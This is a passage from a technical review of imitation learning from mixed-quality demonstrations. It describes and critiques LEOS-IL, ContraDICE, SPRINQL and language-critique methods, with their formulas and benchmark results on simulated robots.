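Pr(i | s, a) ∝ n_i [α_i x + (1 − α_i)(1 − x)]

where n_i is the demonstrator's share of the data. The network outputs x, and a fixed final layer converts it into a prediction of the name. Training the network to predict names therefore also trains the score.

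The formula requires the values of α_i, so LEOS-IL alternates between two estimates:

1. Give each demonstrator a random expertise between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train the classifier using the current values.
3. Set each α_i to the fraction of that demonstrator's pairs with a score above 0.5, then return to step 2.

Sometimes the estimates collapse to nearly the same value for everyone. If their variance is below 0.0005, LEOS-IL starts again from new random values.

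The identification problem remains because replacing every α_i with 1 − α_i and x with 1 − x leaves the formula unchanged. The names therefore separate the data into two groups without showing which group is good. To settle this, LEOS-IL has an expert check the predicted labels of five pairs, and reverses all the labels if most of the five are wrong.

In its second stage, LEOS-IL trains a policy online by reinforcement learning in the environment, with −log(1 − x) as the reward. During training, it updates the score by treating the learner's attempts as suboptimal, and repeatedly relabels the highest-scoring fraction k of the pool as optimal. It stops relabelling when the selected pairs stabilise, because a good learner's attempts eventually resemble the expert's.

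### LEOS-IL's results

Pan and colleagues used the same pools as in their GAIL experiments, with six demonstrators whose expertise levels were evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.05 to 0.15. The table includes two of their baselines. RIL assumes that most of the data is good, while ILEED estimates each demonstrator's expertise but treats mistakes as nearly random. The scores are raw returns averaged over five runs.

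| Robot | Expertise | RIL | ILEED | LEOS-IL | Optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.1–0.9 | 102 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1–0.9 | 1,632 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer | 0.1–0.9 | 29 | 17 | 305 | 340 |
| Walker2d | 0.1–0.9 | 1,187 | 440 | 3,959 | 5,639 |
| Ant | 0.05–0.15 | 2 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05–0.15 | 964 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 15,948 |
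| Swimmer | 0.05–0.15 | 45 | 34 | 195 | 340 |
| Walker2d | 0.05–0.15 | 1,140 | 605 | 2,962 | 5,639 |

LEOS-IL did far better than every method that used the whole pool. For three robots in the wide range and for Ant in the low range, it even beat GAIL trained on only the optimal pairs. On Ant, data from two demonstrators worked about as well as data from six.

With the wide range, the first stage classified over 99.9% of the pairs correctly, and its estimates of expertise were off by less than 0.004 on average. With the low range, accuracy fell to between 86% and 97%, and because only one pair in ten was optimal, between 21% and 57% of the pairs labelled optimal were mislabelled. Relabelling in the second stage reduced this share to 12% or less. Without relabelling, the return on Ant fell from 5,932 to 3,316.

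Part of this improvement depends on knowing κ. Pan and colleagues set k to the true share of optimal data, 0.5 or 0.1, so the relabelled set always had the right size. On Ant with low expertise, setting k too low was much safer than setting it too high. A k of 0.05 made almost no difference, but 0.15 reduced the return to 3,663 and 0.2 reduced it to 1,757. The first stage's estimates of expertise on this task average 0.20, so an engineer who used them to choose k would have picked the worst of these values.

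The assumed share of expert data also needs to be chosen carefully. The score uses 0.5, whatever the pool contains. With a share of 0.4 or less, the first stage labelled nothing in the low-expertise Ant pool as optimal. With 0.6, the return was 2,928.

### When the names or the answers mislead

Recording names takes almost no effort, and an expert can check five pairs quickly. One check gave similar results on Ant, but if 90% of the labels are right, a single random check has a 10% chance of landing on a wrong one and reversing them all. That would train the robot to copy the worse behaviour. With five checks, the chance that most land on wrong labels is below 1%.

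The names can also mislead. In these experiments, every pair came from one of the same two policies, as the model assumes, but real operators have personal habits. If the most skilled operator happens to approach every block from the left, the classifier can use that habit to recognise the operator, and LEOS-IL may then reward approaching from the left as if it were a skill.

Even with a perfect score, the learner may not recover the expert's occupancy measure because, as Pan and colleagues warn, a policy can earn more by concentrating on the highest-scoring pairs. They prove that the learner recovers the expert's behaviour only under a condition that rules out such gains. The two-action example violates that condition. If x is the exact probability that a pool transition came from the expert, it is 0.79 for the square grip and 0.01 for the corner grip, and the rewards are 1.57 and 0.01.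 Always gripping squarely then earns 1.57 on average, while copying the expert earns 1.49. This does no harm here, but as with ORIL's reward, the learner may lose all but one of several equally good actions.

### ContraDICE: labelled bad examples

ContraDICE, whose expert-only version outscored ReCOIL in the reruns by Hoang and colleagues, uses a small set of bad demonstrations as well as an expert set and an unlabelled pool. Write d_B for the occupancy measure of the bad examples. ContraDICE minimises

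KL(d‖d_E) − α·KL(d‖d_B)

The first term is also in DemoDICE's objective, and the second pushes the learner away from the bad examples. Subtracting a divergence normally makes such a problem hard to solve, because the result may have many local minima. Expanding the logarithms shows when this does not happen:

(1 − α) Σ d log d − Σ d (log d_E − α log d_B)

The sum of d log d is convex and the other part is linear in d, so the expression is convex if α is at most 1. At α = 1 the convex part disappears, leaving ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward log(d_E/d_B), but the algorithm requires α below 1. Hoang and colleagues note that the argument works for the KL divergence but not for f-divergences in general, so the χ² divergence used in ReCOIL would not give the same guarantee.

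ContraDICE trains two discriminators, one to compare the expert set with the pool and one to compare the bad set with the pool. Their estimated log-ratios give the pseudo-reward log(d_E/d_U) − α log(d_B/d_U), which ContraDICE uses to fit a value function, Q. The policy then clones recorded actions with weights exp(Q/β), where β is a constant. As in DemoDICE, hidden expert data cause no bias at the population level, so the method needs no estimate of κ.

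Hoang and colleagues avoid an unstable exponential by replacing it with a straight line that never lies above it. This gives a lower bound on the quantity that training minimises over Q. A small value of the bound does not guarantee a small value of the original, so the justification for this step is mainly practical.

### Comparison with four earlier methods

The tests use the same 18 datasets as the ReCOIL reruns, with one labelled expert trajectory each. The bad set holds 10 trajectories for the walking robots and 25 for the simulated hand and the kitchen, all from the same source as the suboptimal part of the pool. SafeDICE, an earlier method that learns to avoid behaviour labelled as bad, was trained on only the bad set and the pool, while SMODICE, ILID and ReCOIL were trained on only the expert set and the pool. The table averages the normalised scores within each group.

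| Pool | SMODICE | ILID | ReCOIL | SafeDICE | ContraDICE, no bad set | ContraDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, random data | 43.1 | 68.7 | 42.3 | 15.4 | 90.5 | 100.1 |
| Walking robots, medium data | 47.5 | 64.4 | 65.4 | 60.5 | 80.4 | 99.2 |
| Hand, cloned policies | 2.9 | 0.6 | 25.8 | 5.0 | 65.0 | 91.3 |
| Hand, human data | −0.2 | 1.6 | 96.4 | 5.8 | 103.1 | 107.3 |
| Kitchen | 4.3 | 20.3 | 49.7 | 2.2 | 33.1 | 51.0 |
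| All 18 datasets | 21.2 | 32.4 | 56.6 | 19.5 | 78.8 | 94.1 |

ContraDICE had the highest score on 17 of the 18 datasets. The bad examples added about 15 points on average, as shown by the difference between the last two columns. Most of ContraDICE's lead over the other methods therefore comes from the rest of its design.

Some of those 15 points may not come from the labels either. More than 95% of the transitions in the walking robots' pools come from the same source as the bad set, so d_B and d_U are nearly equal wherever the expert never goes. There the pseudo-reward is close to log(d_E/d_U). The algorithm divides it by 1 − α before exponentiating, so the usual α of 0.6 raises the density ratio to the power 2.5. This favours expert-like transitions more strongly even if the bad set adds no information. Hoang and colleagues also chose α and β separately for most datasets, with α between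 0.2 and 0.8.

DWBC adapted to use the bad set too averaged only 9.2. This is weak evidence against DWBC itself, because the adaptation subtracts one discriminator's output from the other's. The difference can be zero or negative, and DWBC's formula for the expert weights doesn't work for those values.

### When the bad examples are wrong

Ten bad trajectories were enough for ContraDICE to reach its best performance on the walking robots and the hand. Hoang and colleagues suggest that a user can pick them from the pool, which is easy when nearly all the trajectories in it are bad. The random HalfCheetah pool holds about 1,000 random trajectories and 30 expert ones, so ten trajectories picked at random would include no expert ones about three times in four.

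They assume correct labels and name noisy ones as future work, but the objective suggests which errors would matter. In a task with one state, the best policy is

d ∝ (d_E / d_B^α)^{1/(1−α)}

With α = 0.5 and correct labels in the two-action example, the learner grips squarely more than 99.9% of the time, which puts it further from the bad behaviour than the expert is. If half the bad set came from the expert, the learner would still grip squarely 99.7% of the time. If all of it did, the two divergences would combine into (1 − α)·KL(d‖d_E) and the learner would copy the expert exactly. The clean expert set therefore protects the method from this kind of mislabelling.

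Demonstrations that failed for some other reason are more dangerous, because the learner can come to avoid actions that didn't cause the failure. In the ORIL example, the expert uses two equally good grips, left and right, half the time each. Suppose 70% of the grips in the bad demonstrations are from the left, but the operators failed because they dropped the block later. With α = 0.5 the learner grips from the left 30% of the time, and with α = 0.8 only 3%.

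### SPRINQL: ranked levels of skill

Labels can also distinguish more than two levels of quality. *SPRINQL* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) considers demonstrations sorted into several levels, such as those from specialists, experienced general practitioners and less experienced ones. It matches a mixture of the levels, with weights that fall from the best level to the worst. Matching alone would still copy some poor behaviour. In the two-action example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would lead to the good grip 77% of the time instead of 95%.

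SPRINQL therefore adds a penalty that keeps the learned reward close to a reference reward, which is higher for data from better levels. The penalty makes the original problem non-convex, so the method optimises a lower bound that depends only on a value function. Unlike most methods for mixed data, it does not assume that the lower levels contain any expert-quality behaviour.

Someone has to sort the demonstrators, which takes less work than scoring every action but gives cruder information. The reference reward ranks sources rather than individual actions. If the expert uses the corner grip even once, that grip is by definition in the top level with the square grip. If someone ranks a weak demonstrator above a strong one, both the weights and the reference reward favour the wrong data.

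### Language critiques

A score or a rank does not show how to correct an action. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add short written comments to every transition. Each comment can cover the current stage of the task, whether the action helps, and how to move. For a robot closing a box, the comment might be that the robot should fetch the lid, that its action is good, and that it should move gently forward.

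People do not write these comments one by one. A program extracts features such as the distance to an object, applies hand-written rules and assembles the text from stock phrases. Training then has two parts:

1. Fine-tune a small language model, with 135 million parameters, to predict the comment from the state and action. This uses the whole pool, including the poor demonstrations.
2. Freeze that model and train the policy on the expert set, using ordinary cloning plus a language loss.

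The full loss is

L_BC + λ·max(0, ℓ_π − ℓ_E)

where ℓ_E measures how poorly the language model predicts the expert's comments from the expert's actions, and ℓ_π does the same using the policy's actions. Plain cloning treats two errors of the same size alike. The language loss gives more weight to an error that would change the comment, for example by making the gripper miss the lid. The poor demonstrations never enter the cloning term and affect the policy only through what the language model has learned from them.

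Yang and colleagues prove that a small language loss implies a small shortfall in return if actions with different consequences receive distinguishable comments. The guarantee fails when the rules assign the same comment to a good move and a near miss.

The experiments covered eight tasks, with 50 trials in each of five runs. The table shows success rates in per cent. LC-BC is the method applied to behaviour cloning, and "Categories" is a version that gives the same information as category labels instead of text.

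| Task | BC on the expert set | DWBC | DemoDICE | ILID | Categories | LC-BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 79.6 | 85.2 | 78.0 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 81.6 |
| Parking | 96.4 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| Sweeping a block | 76.0 | 66.0 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| Closing a box | 54.8 | 64.8 | 82.0 | 69.6 | 82.0 | 80.4 |
| Pushing two blocks | 34.4 | 26.0 | 3.6 | 28.4 | 40.4 | 47.2 |
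| Inserting a peg | 66.4 | 60.8 | 67.2 | 59.6 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| Hammering | 96.0 | 88.0 | 96.8 | 90.4 | 75.6 | 99.2 |
| Moving a ball | 70.8 | 48.0 | 65.2 | 80.8 | 66.8 | 71.2 |

LC-BC averages 79.2, compared with 71.8 for cloning and 74.7 for ILID, the best of the earlier methods, but LC-BC has the highest score on only three tasks, including a tie. The version with categories averages 74.2, and more than half of its gap to LC-BC comes from the hammering task, so the evidence that text works better than categories is limited. Adding the language loss to a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise, raised the average from 79.1 to 82.6.

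### Comments instead of a clean expert set

The comments can also replace the expert set, because they directly indicate which actions are good. Yang and colleagues selected runs of actions that the comments marked as good, and gave every method the same selection as expert data. When they required just two such actions in a row, only 23% of the selection for sweeping and 33% for box closing was expert data. LC-BC succeeded 72% of the time at sweeping and 71% at box closing, compared with 53% and 50% for cloning. Requiring ten in a row raised the expert shares to 84% and 87%. Cloning then did better than LC-BC at sweeping (95% to 88%) but worse at box closing (85% to 94%).

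Wrong comments removed most of the benefit. On the box task, randomly shuffling the comments reduced LC-BC's score from 80.4% to 55.6%, about the same as cloning alone. With comments written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, it scored 55.2%. Those comments matched the rules only 46% of the time on whether an action was good, and only 19% on how to move. A newer model might do better.

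Shuffling tests the effect of random errors, but not consistent ones. If the rules labelled every good action bad and every bad action good, the language loss would still work with a clean expert set, because it only trains the policy to receive the same comments as the expert. Without a clean set, the reversed labels would cause the worst demonstrations to be selected as expert data.

The main drawback is that someone must write rules for each task. Yang and colleagues state in their method section that the rules use no privileged information about the environment, but they list reliance on privileged state information among the limitations. Either way, an engineer who can write rules that judge every action is already close to writing a reward, which imitation learning is meant to avoid. Such rules are also harder to write for walking, because it is difficult to describe in words what separates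 a good movement from a bad one.
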